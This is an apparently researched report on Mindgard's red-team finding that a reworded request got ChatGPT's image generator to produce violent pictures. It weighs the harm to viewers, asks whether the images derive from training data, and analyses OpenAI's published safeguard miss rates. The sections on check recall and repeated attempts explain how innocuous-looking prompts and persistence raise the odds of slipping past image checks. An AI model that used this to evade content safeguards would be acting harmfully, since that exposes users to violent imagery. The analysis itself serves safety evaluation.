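Several critics said that Mindgard might as well have searched Google for gore. They are right that such material is easy to find. In *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2025) asked Israelis about the gory videos they had seen after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Of those who followed the news on Telegram, 88.4% had seen such videos there, compared with 59.3% for Instagram and 55.4% for TikTok. The rates would presumably be lower in an ordinary week.

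Unlike someone who searches for gore, though, someone who tries a joke about a missing photo hasn't chosen to see it. Search engines also find pictures that already exist. If a hoaxer passes off an old photograph as a new crime, a fact-checker can expose the hoax by finding the original, but a newly generated picture has no original to find.

### Mindgard's motives and the cost of filters

Besides calling Mindgard's account an advertisement, some critics thought it unprofessional of Jim Nightingale to write about his tears. One suspected that the boxes covering parts of the published pictures hid nothing, but the BBC's descriptions make that hard to believe. If the finding had no substance, OpenAI could have replied that the pictures were within its rules, but it added safeguards instead. That suggests OpenAI saw something to fix, though it does not prove there was a danger, because a company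 may add safeguards merely to end bad publicity.

The objection about filters is harder to dismiss. One commenter feared that complaints like Mindgard's would leave ordinary people with a weakened AI while companies and governments kept the full version, and thought this inequality worse than scary pictures. Whether that would happen depends on the repair. Training ChatGPT to notice a missing photo would take nothing away from users, while a stricter image check would block more harmless requests. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid repairs that block harmless requests, but OpenAI should still fix the fault.

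### People who see such a picture unprepared

One Hacker News commenter, who claimed to research trigger warnings, doubted that many people would come across the prompt by accident. Another replied that about 100,000 people had read the original joke on X. If a tenth of them tried it, and one picture in a hundred was violent, 100 people would have unexpectedly seen a violent picture. Both rates are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can determine the real ones.

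The effect of such pictures on viewers is better studied, although mostly with real violence. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviewed research on graphic news images, including the three researchers' own work on the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. For *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* (2020), they and a colleague surveyed 4,675 Americans two to four weeks after the bombing and 3,598 six months later. People who had more often seen bloody images had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress after six months, more fear of terrorism and more difficulty in daily life. This held even after the researchers accounted for the hours of coverage people had followed. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* (Robert, Stene and colleagues, 2021) replicated the general link between coverage and symptoms with 1,760 people in France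 after the Paris attacks of 2015.

The Israeli study supports the same conclusion. Yamin's team surveyed 2,536 Jewish adults seven to eight weeks after the attacks and analysed the 2,341 who had not been directly affected. A questionnaire indicated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 7.7% of those who had watched no news and no gory videos in the first week, and in 31.7% of those who had watched more than eight hours of news a day and at least five gory videos. These groups also differed in news consumption, so gore alone can't account for the gap. After adjustment for news hours, age, sex and other factors, each step up the scale of exposure to gory videos was associated with 26% higher odds of PTSD.

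None of these surveys can establish that the images caused the symptoms, because frightened people may also watch more. Holman and colleagues acknowledge this, although some of their studies had records of people's mental health from before the event. The surveys also concern pictures of real attacks, often on the viewers' own country, that people saw repeatedly, which is a much greater exposure than a single invented picture from ChatGPT. The best evidence that one viewing can matter comes from brain-imaging experiments that the review describes, in which traumatic footage activated fear circuits and the activity was linked to later flashbacks.

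In *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 109 people, mostly students, a mixture of photographs and AI-made counterparts without telling them where the pictures came from. The unpleasant ones included injuries and mutilation. Emotional pictures of both kinds produced stronger ratings and brain responses than neutral ones, but the effects were generally weaker for the AI-made pictures. On one measure of brain activity, in the second of two rounds, the effect size was 0.79 for the photographs and 0.63 for the AI versions.

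The image models in that experiment were much older than ChatGPT Images 2.0, so the difference may have narrowed since. Realism does seem to matter. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports an experiment with 552 people in which highly realistic pictures raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair more than twice as much as less realistic ones. But unconvincing pictures can upset people too. Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, accepted some pictures that looked plainly artificial. Their 80 negative scenes included many accidents and injuries, and the 74 viewers still rated the more negative scenes as more arousing, which is the usual pattern.

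ChatGPT's users also know, or should know, that its pictures are invented. Holman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed people gory pictures and told some of them that the pictures were Hollywood fakes. Men who believed this rated the pictures less negatively, while women rated them as negatively as before. However, these ratings don't measure distress. The supposed restoration may also briefly obscure the fact that the picture is invented, since a user who asked for a repaired photo might wonder whose photo it is.

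Experiments give little support for the idea that warning people about distressing material helps them. Holman and colleagues think surprise may make the effects of such material worse, and if so, a warning should help. Payton Jones, then at Harvard, and colleagues randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read distressing passages from world literature with or without a trigger warning. They found no evidence that the warnings helped, even when a passage matched the reader's own trauma (*Helping or Harming?*, 2020). Bridgland, Jones and Bellet later compared 12 studies of warnings in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. In the five that measured anxiety before people saw the material, those who had read a warning were more anxious, according to Medical Xpress (2023), and the warnings did not reduce distress afterwards.

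These results weaken but don't defeat the argument that ChatGPT's pictures are especially harmful because nobody expects them. The survivors saw text rather than pictures, and warnings have a purpose besides reducing distress. A reader commented under the Association for Psychological Science's *The Following News Release Contains Potentially Disturbing Content* that survivors of sexual abuse first used such warnings so that others could decide whether to read on. ChatGPT doesn't offer people that choice, whether or not they would use it.

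The distress usually seems to pass quickly. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a study in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest immediately afterwards and lower two and fourteen days later. Students with probable PTSD were more distressed at all three points, more likely because of their existing symptoms than the passage. A survivor of violence who gets one of ChatGPT's pictures may be briefly distressed, perhaps more than other users, but no study here shows that a single generated picture causes lasting illness.

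### Testers and moderators

One critic said that someone so upset by such pictures shouldn't be a red-teamer, just as a person afraid of violent confrontation shouldn't join the police. The comparison is a better argument against the critic's view, because police investigators do suffer from what they see at work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) groups red-teamers with them, along with journalists, emergency responders and content moderators. Moderators review disturbing posts for social media companies, and some have developed PTSD that lasted long after they left the job.

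Moderators judge what other people have made, while red-teamers have to think of something terrible, get the model to produce it, write down how bad it is and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this active role carries its own mental health risks. Interviews in *AURA* (2024) support the argument. The better some workers were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made it do. One liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because they could then think, "okay, I didn't come up with this."

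Milder work can also upset people. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators who rated the safety of AI-generated images described some as vile, alarming or disgusting, and worried that others with traumatic memories would suffer more. Some annotators had reacted to distorted faces, or to red paint that looked like blood.

Nightingale's tears thus fit what other testers have reported. It is unclear how common such distress is among red-teamers, because most of the evidence comes from interviews and written comments. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that there is little empirical research on the subject. Nightingale's job also required him to look for bad pictures. His distress is a good reason for firms like Mindgard to look after their staff, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such pictures.

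### People whose likeness could be used

None of the June pictures showed an identifiable person, but Mindgard also warned about deepfakes of real people, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026).

Such abuse does happen. In January 2024, explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The month before, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, had found a way to get violent and explicit pictures past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model. Jones told Washington state's attorney general that the Swift images were an example of the abuse he had feared, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Engineer Says Company Thwarted Attempt To Expose DALL-E 3*. More recent examples are the Grok tests, in which reporters got sexualised images from most of their prompts, and Mindgard's own work in February on nude images with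 the faces of public figures. In 2025 OpenAI also loosened its restrictions on images of public figures, who had to opt out if they didn't want to appear, according to USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

The reworded request adds little to this record. It produced pictures of invented people, but an abuser wants pictures of a particular person. The abuser would have to name that person or upload a photo, which gives other safeguards something to detect. If the image check passes a realistic picture of a bound woman with an invented face, it might also pass one with a real face, but Mindgard's June pictures don't show whether it would.

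### Fake crime scenes and the public

Many people would struggle to recognise a good fake. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort 20 pictures at a time into real and AI-generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and improved little with practice. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, mostly simple portraits, so people may do better with a crowded crime scene, which gives an image model more to get wrong. But they may do worse with pictures from newer models.

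By April 2025, according to USENIX, security reports had confirmed that people were using ChatGPT's image generator to fabricate photos of accidents. In a widely shared demonstration, one user added scratches and a dent to a photo of an undamaged car bumper, which could support a false insurance claim. Misleading AI images have also circulated as news. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using social media posts whose pictures journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as both AI-generated and misleading.

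None of these cases involves a picture made with the reworded request, which would be of little use to a forger. A hoax about a murder needs a specific street or victim, or at least a specific town, but the user can't choose the scene that the request returns. A forger would do better to describe the scene in detail, and would then have to get past the prompt check. As with deepfakes, Mindgard's finding matters here mainly for what it revealed about the image check.

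### How well the evidence supports each harm

Some people who test these systems have experienced distress, but there is no evidence of how common this is. Faked accident photos and sexual deepfakes are also documented, but people made them by other means and would have done so even if nobody had found the reworded request.

Some users who tried the joke plausibly got a picture that upset them for hours or days, and survivors of violence plausibly took it harder. A harasser or forger could also plausibly exploit the same weakness in the image check. Lasting trauma from one such picture is speculative, as are a public panic or a false accusation based on a murder scene that the reworded request produced.

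The critics were right that the pictures were not spontaneous and that the likely harm to any one user is small. But ChatGPT has so many users that a small harm can still affect a lot of people.

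## Do the images come from violent photographs in the training data?

Jim Nightingale believes the pictures ChatGPT gave him are based on real victims. Malwarebytes quotes him as writing that the dead woman in one of them isn't real, "but she is based on someone", or perhaps on several murdered women. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't search it to check. The best evidence comes from other image models, whose training data researchers could search or control, and from OpenAI's statements about its own filters.

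### How an image model learns

An image model learns from pictures paired with text, such as a photo of a beach and its caption. The two main methods are diffusion and autoregression.

Diffusion models learn by cleaning up damaged pictures. In the version that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe, the training program takes a clean picture x and mixes in random noise ε:

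noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

When a is close to 1, the picture is almost intact, and when a is close to 0, it is almost all noise. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and predicts the noise. The program squares the error, adjusts the model slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with other pictures and other amounts of noise. The caption helps because a pale band under heavy noise could be sand or snow, and the word "beach" makes sand the better guess. Over many pictures, the model learns which shapes and textures go with which words. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. There is no photograph under this noise, so the model produces a picture that would fit the prompt.

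Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece. In training, they predict each piece of a real picture from the accompanying text and the earlier pieces, much as a chat model predicts the next word. When they make a new picture, each finished piece influences later ones, so a dark stain in one corner can make blood more likely elsewhere.

In March 2025, OpenAI described the new image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike the earlier DALL·E, which used diffusion. The new generator may have combined the two methods. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes a whiteboard sketch of a transformer, the type of network behind chat models, feeding a diffusion stage. The newsletter Interconnects AI guessed at a similar design. Images 2.0 probably made Mindgard's pictures, but its system card doesn't describe its design.

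Which method the model uses matters little for Nightingale's claim, because both can learn which pictures and words occur together and how often. OpenAI says it trained the 2025 model on this pattern, which it calls "the joint distribution of online images and text".

### When the request names no subject

When a prompt leaves a detail open, the model tends to fill it in with whatever its training made likely. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with prompts that asked for a person without mentioning gender, and 79% of the pictures of individuals showed men. The model learned this tendency from many pictures, so no single photograph explains it.

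The chat model may also add details missing from the user's request. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company tuned ChatGPT to expand a vague request into a more detailed prompt before sending it to the image model. If ChatGPT still did this in 2026, the idea of a bound woman in a dirty room could have come from crime novels or court reports in the chat model's training text.

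OpenAI had already seen an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally make suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts, including one that described a picnic. By launch, the rate had fallen to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to provoke the fault.

An invented example shows how a hint in the wording can have a large effect. Suppose a model has learned from 10,000 pictures, of which 100, or 1%, are violent. The captions of 50 violent pictures contain a certain hint, and so do those of 99 of the 9,900 others. The hint is therefore 50 times likelier with a violent picture (50% against 1%). If the model follows these proportions, a prompt that contains the hint and nothing else gives a violent picture about a third of the time:

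(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.50 / 1.49 ≈ 34%

Many diffusion models also exaggerate the prompt's effect. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that the open model Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, then multiplies the difference. Doubling the difference roughly squares the factor of 50, which raises the chance of a violent picture in the invented example to 96%.

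In this example, 99% of the training pictures are harmless, yet violent images are a common result and can become the usual one. Violent output therefore doesn't show that the training data is full of violent pictures. It could come from a small share of violent pictures that are strongly associated with the words in the prompt.

### Three possible origins

Nightingale's remark and Mindgard's complaint about "offensive imagery" could refer to quite different things. ChatGPT may have copied one real photograph. It may have blended photographs of real victims, taking the wounds from one and the pose from another. Or it may have combined harmless and fictional images, such as a portrait, a cellar, a film still and stage blood.

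Finding a near-identical photograph in the training data would be good evidence of copying, and so would getting the same picture repeatedly from one prompt. To establish blending, someone would have to retrain the model without the photographs of victims and find that it could no longer make such pictures, or made them less convincingly. If the retrained model made them just as well, composition would be the better explanation.

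The face in a generated picture may derive from portraits of living people and the head wound from a surgical textbook. In a loose sense, every generated picture derives from all the training pictures, because they all shaped the model. Nightingale's claim is interesting only if it means that photographs of murdered women made a particular difference.

### How often models copy

Nasr and colleagues looked for copies of training pictures in the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, generated 500 images for each, and looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same image. Of the 175 million images, 94 met their strict definition of a copy. When they also checked by eye, the total rose to 109.

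The researchers seem to have found fewer than one copied photograph per million generated images, but this rate is misleading because they counted each photograph once, however many times the model reproduced it. About one in 3,200 captions produced a copy. Even that probably overstates the risk for ordinary prompts, since the researchers chose the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised and used their exact captions. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

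Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied more than Stable Diffusion. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures that the researchers tried. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in its data, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. A model can therefore copy even a rare photograph, but the risk is greater for a notorious one that hundreds of websites have reprinted.

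OpenAI found the same link between duplicates and copying in DALL·E 2. In 2022 it reported that the model had copied training images for a few hundred of 50,000 prompts. Almost all the copied images were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI removed the duplicates, almost a quarter of the data set, and the retrained model produced no copies in the same test. OpenAI has not published such a test for Images 2.0.

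Copying is thus the least likely origin of Mindgard's pictures. The reworded request was not the caption of any known photograph, and the examples show different victims and settings. But the strict definition of a copy excludes some troubling cases, such as Stable Diffusion's ability to draw a recognisable Barack Obama without reproducing any particular photograph of him. That prompt, however, named a man whose face is all over the web, while Mindgard's named nobody.

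### Violence in web-scraped collections

Blending would require photographs of real victims in the data. The best-known public evidence about such material comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that compiles lists of captioned pictures on the web. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from one of these lists. OpenAI has not said that it used the lists, so they show only what a company is likely to find if it collects pictures from the web without careful filtering.

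*Multimodal datasets* (2021) audited an early list of about 414 million entries and reported that people had found violent and pornographic pictures in it even when they searched for harmless things. For its successor, which has more than five billion entries, LAION trained a classifier to tag sexual pictures. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), it caught 96.45% of them and wrongly tagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. That tag did not cover gore, although LAION also used a broader classifier for inappropriate pictures. Nearly 30% of the entries in the English-language part were duplicates, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), and duplicates make a model more likely to copy its training pictures.

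In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 illegal images of child sexual abuse through LAION's list, according to Fortune (2023). LAION later released a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, or about one entry in 2.5 million (*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, 2025). If material that is illegal almost everywhere got in, photographs of murder victims very probably did too, because news and shock sites can often publish them lawfully. These audits don't establish how many.

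Schramowski and colleagues found that a bias in the data carried over into the generated pictures. They searched the English-language list for a neutral phrase about the human body combined with the name of each of 50 countries. With Japan, 90% of the closest pictures showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22%. Stable Diffusion then produced nudity more than 75% of the time for the Japanese version of the phrase, compared with 35% on average. The phrase did not mention nudity, so the model had added it based on what its data associated with the words. Mindgard suspects that ChatGPT did something similar with violence.

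The same researchers built a test called I2P and presented it at a conference in 2023. It contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, and an automatic check rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion made inappropriate pictures 39% of the time, and 43% of the time for prompts in the violence category. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers found the prompts by searching a gallery for pictures that matched words for violence, sex and similar themes. Their classifiers also wrongly flagged roughly 9% of pictures. Still, the test showed that a prompt without offensive words can readily produce an offensive picture.

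### What happens when the violent pictures are gone

Those studies examined finished models, whose training differed in many ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) instead trained the same model several times and changed only the pictures it learned from. The share of unsafe training pictures ranged from zero to 9.6%, and "unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and disasters. Each model then made 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts meant to provoke unsafe results.

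| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The table supports part of Mindgard's argument, since training on more unsafe pictures led to more unsafe results. But the model trained on none still produced unsafe images about 17% of the time, nearly two-thirds of the highest rate. When the prompts were harmless, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever its training data. The reworded request falls somewhere between the two kinds of prompt, because it mentioned nothing violent but hinted at strong material.

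Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the supposedly clean data still contained unsafe pictures that the classifier had missed. They discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7% of the total, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of their training pictures had come from other image models, but training on 1.5 million real web pictures instead gave a higher rate, 23.1%. Replacing the part of the model that processes the prompt with a version adjusted for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to the model's ability to combine what it has learned.

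A category's effect also wasn't proportional to its share of the data. At 1.2% contamination, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-percentage-point rise in unsafe results. So counting gory photographs in the training data would be a poor way to predict how much gore a model produces.

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, seem at first to contradict these results. They treated 131 classes of dogs and related animals as safe and 869 other classes of objects and animals as forbidden. A model trained only on the safe classes produced the forbidden ones at most 2% of the time, compared with 56% to 67% for models trained on all the classes. So removing a concept from the training data can largely keep it out of the images.

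The likely explanation is that some concepts are easier to assemble from parts than others. An image model can make a murder scene from a person lying down, a bare floor and red liquid, but pictures of dogs don't supply the parts of a garbage truck. Sundara Rajan and colleagues demonstrated this kind of transfer with a model that had seen thick strokes only on the handwritten digits 5 to 9, yet could draw a thick 3. In the same way, a model could put stage blood from a film still on a face from a portrait.

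By this reasoning, composition could account for most of what the accounts describe in Mindgard's pictures, including the bound woman and the dirty room, but it is a less convincing explanation for the severe head wound. A model can't learn what torn skin looks like from red paint, so a realistic wound suggests that the training data included images of wounds. Those could have come from medical photographs, war reporting or film make-up rather than photographs of murder victims. Blending in Nightingale's sense remains possible, but nothing published makes it the best explanation. Grok's pictures are more stylised, but tuning or safeguards could have caused that difference, so it doesn't settle the question.

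Image models seem to produce gore readily. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) gave harmful prompts to five open models with their external filters off, and people judged 1,500 of the pictures. Prompts for gore produced harmful content 89.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for sexual content. One possible explanation is that developers filtered sex out of their training data more thoroughly than violence, and the researchers note that many filters concentrate on sex. Another is that gore is easier to compose from other things.

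### What OpenAI says it filters

OpenAI foresaw something like the June pictures in 2022, when it warned in its account of DALL·E 2 that, without filtering of the training data, the model "might even return such images unintentionally in response to seemingly innocuous prompts". It therefore trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, and removed what they flagged. It set them to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed broke no rule. In a trial with an earlier model, the version trained on filtered data generally made less explicit and graphic pictures when asked for such content.

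As a side effect, the filters made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, probably in part because the web shows women in sexual contexts more often. When OpenAI asked the filtered model for a chief executive, it drew almost only men. OpenAI corrected much of the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training, which brought the change in each word's frequency to about 1%.

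Other filters have had similar side effects. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that removing pictures of children to prevent abuse imagery can also weaken or change a model's concept of related things, such as mothers and playgrounds. A filter for wounds could likewise affect pictures of nurses, boxers or battlefields. Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss of quality after filtering out only 1.2% of the pictures. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did see a loss, but they withheld most of their classes. The loss seems to depend on how much other material is removed along with the forbidden material.

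Another objection to complete removal, from Schramowski and colleagues, is that their method for steering a model away from violence relies on the model having learned what violence looks like. They expect it to work less well without that training. OpenAI could still train its image check on gory pictures that it kept out of the image model's training data.

OpenAI had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures by the time it trained DALL·E 3. The 2023 system card says this gave the company more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. OpenAI still tried to remove the most explicit material, including graphic violence, and added narrower filters for particularly important categories. The card gives graphic sexual content and hateful imagery as examples, but doesn't make clear whether gore also got a narrower filter.

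There is no information on the training data for Images 2.0, the model that probably made Mindgard's pictures. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for it has no section on the subject. In the card for Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, OpenAI lists its sources as public material from the internet, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI also says classifiers "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content", and gives sexual content involving a minor as its example.

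The September card's section on training data doesn't mention gore, although the card's safety tests include a category for violence and gore. The phrase "harmful or sensitive content" could well include it, and OpenAI had filtered graphic violence before. But the card doesn't say what share of training pictures OpenAI removed, what share of gory ones the filters missed, or whether OpenAI keeps war photography, forensic pictures or horror films. OpenAI may have good reason to keep some of these, since its rules allow gore in news, history and art.

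### What an audit would have to examine

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records should begin with the logs of Mindgard's sessions. They would show which image model made the pictures and what instruction it received. If the instruction already described a murdered woman, the violent idea came from the chat model or the prompt. The logs would also show whether thinking mode was on. In that mode the system can search the web, so a real photograph might have influenced a picture without being in the training data.

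The next step would be to search the training data for close matches to Mindgard's pictures. The auditor should compare faces, wounds and rooms separately, because a copied face in a new room could escape a comparison of whole pictures. Running the same request many times inside OpenAI would show whether the same woman keeps appearing. Nobody would look at the results unless a program found a match.

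To assess blending, the auditor would need a count of violent pictures by source, such as news, medicine, police files and film, and an estimate of how many the filters missed. The captions are as important as the count because they would show how much more likely the hint in the reworded request is to appear with a violent picture than with a harmless one. In the invented example, it is 50 times more likely.

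Finally, OpenAI could train two small models on samples of its data, one with photographs of real victims and one without, as Friedrich and colleagues did with unsafe pictures in general. If both models produced equally convincing murder scenes, photographs of victims would not be needed to explain Mindgard's pictures. If only the model trained with those photographs did, Nightingale would probably be right.

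## How often do the checks miss a violent image?

In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, the prompt check and the image check together missed about one violating image in 25. But OpenAI used prompts written to provoke forbidden images, which gave the prompt check plenty to detect. OpenAI has published no miss rate for requests like the reworded one, which contained very little for that check to detect.

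### The April 2026 test

For the system card of Images 2.0, OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to make the image model break the rules on violence, sex and other subjects. It scored both checks on the finished pictures, including those the prompt check would normally have prevented. A grader, apparently a reasoning model, judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. By this count, 685 pictures broke the rules.

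The image check caught 598 of them. The prompt check caught 529, but the image check had also caught 469 of those, so the prompt check added only 60. Both checks missed the remaining 27. Recall is the share of violating images that the checks catch:

recall = (598 + 60) / 685 = 658 / 685 ≈ 96.1%

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the hostile prompts led to a safe result. That figure includes the 2,427 pictures that broke no rule, so it would have been 78% even if the checks had caught nothing. It reflects what an attacker would receive, but recall is the measure of how well the checks work, because it leaves out pictures that broke no rule.

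OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode. The first run produced few violating images, so it repeated prompts to get enough for a reliable estimate.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
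| At least one check caught (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes would have shown a violating image about equally often, once in 115 attempts in instant mode and once in 120 in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images because OpenAI had trained it to answer a forbidden request with an acceptable picture, but the checks missed one in eight of the violating images it still produced.

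The prompt check's recall fell from 77% to 48% on the same prompts, probably because thinking mode had already turned the most blatant requests into harmless pictures, leaving the subtler ones. If so, the check would be less likely to catch requests like Mindgard's, which aren't blatant.

If the two checks failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 images in instant mode and about 56 of the 464 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58. On hostile prompts, each check therefore caught much of what the other missed, as OpenAI's argument for layered checks requires.

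### When the request looks innocent

An innocent-looking request can get past the prompt check, leaving only the other layers to catch a violating image. If that check had caught none of the violating images in OpenAI's test, misses would have roughly tripled in instant mode, from 27 to 87, and risen from 58 to 107 in thinking mode.

This does not mean that an innocent-looking request is three times as likely as a hostile one to end in a forbidden picture. It will usually produce fewer violating images to begin with. How often the user sees one depends on both steps:

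chance of seeing a violating image = share of pictures that violate × share of those that the image check misses

The image check missed 12.7% of violating images in instant mode. If 30% of the pictures generated for a request were violent, the user would see a violent one about once in 26 attempts. If 1% were, it would happen about once in 800. Mindgard hasn't published how often the reworded request succeeded, so nobody outside the firm and OpenAI can say which example it is closer to. The image check may also do better or worse on these pictures than on those in the test.

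### Repeated attempts

A user who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 27 in 3,112 chance of getting a violating image past both checks, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in a hundred attempts is:

1 − (1 − 27/3,112)^100 ≈ 58%

The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past the checks is about 8%. If the prompt check caught nothing, 87 misses would remain, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through would be 94%.

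Real attempts are not independent, because some prompts are much better than others at getting past the checks. As an extreme case, suppose that 27 of OpenAI's prompts always worked and the other 3,085 never did. Someone who picked a prompt at random would have the same chance of success, less than 1%, whether they tried it once or a hundred times, while someone who already had one of the 27 would succeed every time.

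*Haste Makes Waste?*, an October 2026 paper on fast image models, reports that the open model SD3.5 Turbo, with no added defence, produced violent pictures 56% of the time on a set of risky prompts. The rate for five tries, apparently the share of prompts that gave at least one violent picture, was 75%. It would have been 98% if every try had an independent 56% chance of producing one, so some prompts evidently produced violence almost every time and others hardly ever.

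The same paper tested DICE, a method for removing unwanted concepts from an image model. DICE cut the single-picture rate from 56% to 22%, but the rate for five tries was still 48%. Testing only one picture per prompt can therefore overstate how well a defence works against someone who keeps trying.

Experienced testers keep the wording that nearly worked and change the rest, so their chances improve as they go. But OpenAI can change a check or suspend an account while the attempts continue. The 58% figure is therefore useful for showing how small risks add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular person.

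The expected number of misses is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. On average, 100,000 hostile prompts like those in OpenAI's test would produce about 870 violating images, whether one person sent them all or 100,000 people sent one each.

### The September results for violence and gore

The April card gives no separate figures for violence. The September card, for Images 2.5, does. OpenAI tested the two versions of the new model, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on another set of hostile prompts. These are the results for violence and gore:

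| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 81.6% | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Safeguards blocked the result | 16.5% | 16.3% | 12.2% |
| User would see a violating image | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |

Sunburst showed violating images at a third of the rate of Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The percentages are probably based on very few violating images. They are consistent with a set of 467 prompts, with nine violating images shown for Images 2.0, three for Sunburst and nine for Flare.

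If those counts are right, at least one of Sunburst's three violent pictures must have come from a prompt that Images 2.0 had handled safely. OpenAI's statistical test looks only at prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. If Sunburst had failed only where Images 2.0 also failed, six prompts would have changed, all for the better, and the improvement would have been significant (p ≈ 0.03), which it wasn't. Sunburst may well be safer than its predecessor, but nine failures against three aren't enough to establish that.

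Flare shows the same pattern as thinking mode. It produced a safe picture significantly more often than Images 2.0, but the user would have seen just as many violent ones because the safeguards blocked fewer. Training an image model to produce less violence doesn't help the user much if the checks miss the violent pictures it still makes.

The table also gives a rough estimate of recall for violence, if we assume that every blocked prompt would otherwise have given the user a violating image. On that assumption, the Images 2.0 safeguards caught 77 of 86 violent images (90%) and 169 of 173 sexual ones (98%). OpenAI's checks therefore seem weaker on violence than on sex, although nine missed violent images are not many to go on. The shares of prompts that showed the user a violating image were still similar, at 2.07% for sexual content and 1.93% for violence, because nearly nine in ten sexual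 prompts would have produced a violating image without the safeguards, compared with fewer than one in five violent prompts.

Across all categories, users would have seen a violating image from Images 2.0 for 1.64% of the prompts in the September test, up from 0.87% in April. At the September rate, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed is 81%, compared with 58% at the April rate. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. The company may have used harder prompts or a stricter grader, so the increase doesn't show that the safeguards got worse over the summer. This uncertainty is a reason not to rely heavily on either rate.

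The September figures also don't cover OpenAI's newest image model, Images 2.6, which the company released on 4 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

### What OpenAI's tests can't measure

OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the models and graded the results, which is normal for a system card. The company published some unflattering numbers, but nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the tests on the same pictures.

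Taking ten judgements from the automated grader reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. If the grader and the image check both pass a realistic crime scene, the picture counts as safe and never appears among the misses. If 1% of the 2,427 pictures the grader labelled harmless in April were in fact harmful, and the checks passed them too, the number of misses would rise from 27 to about 51. In September OpenAI acknowledged that the automated labels may contain errors.

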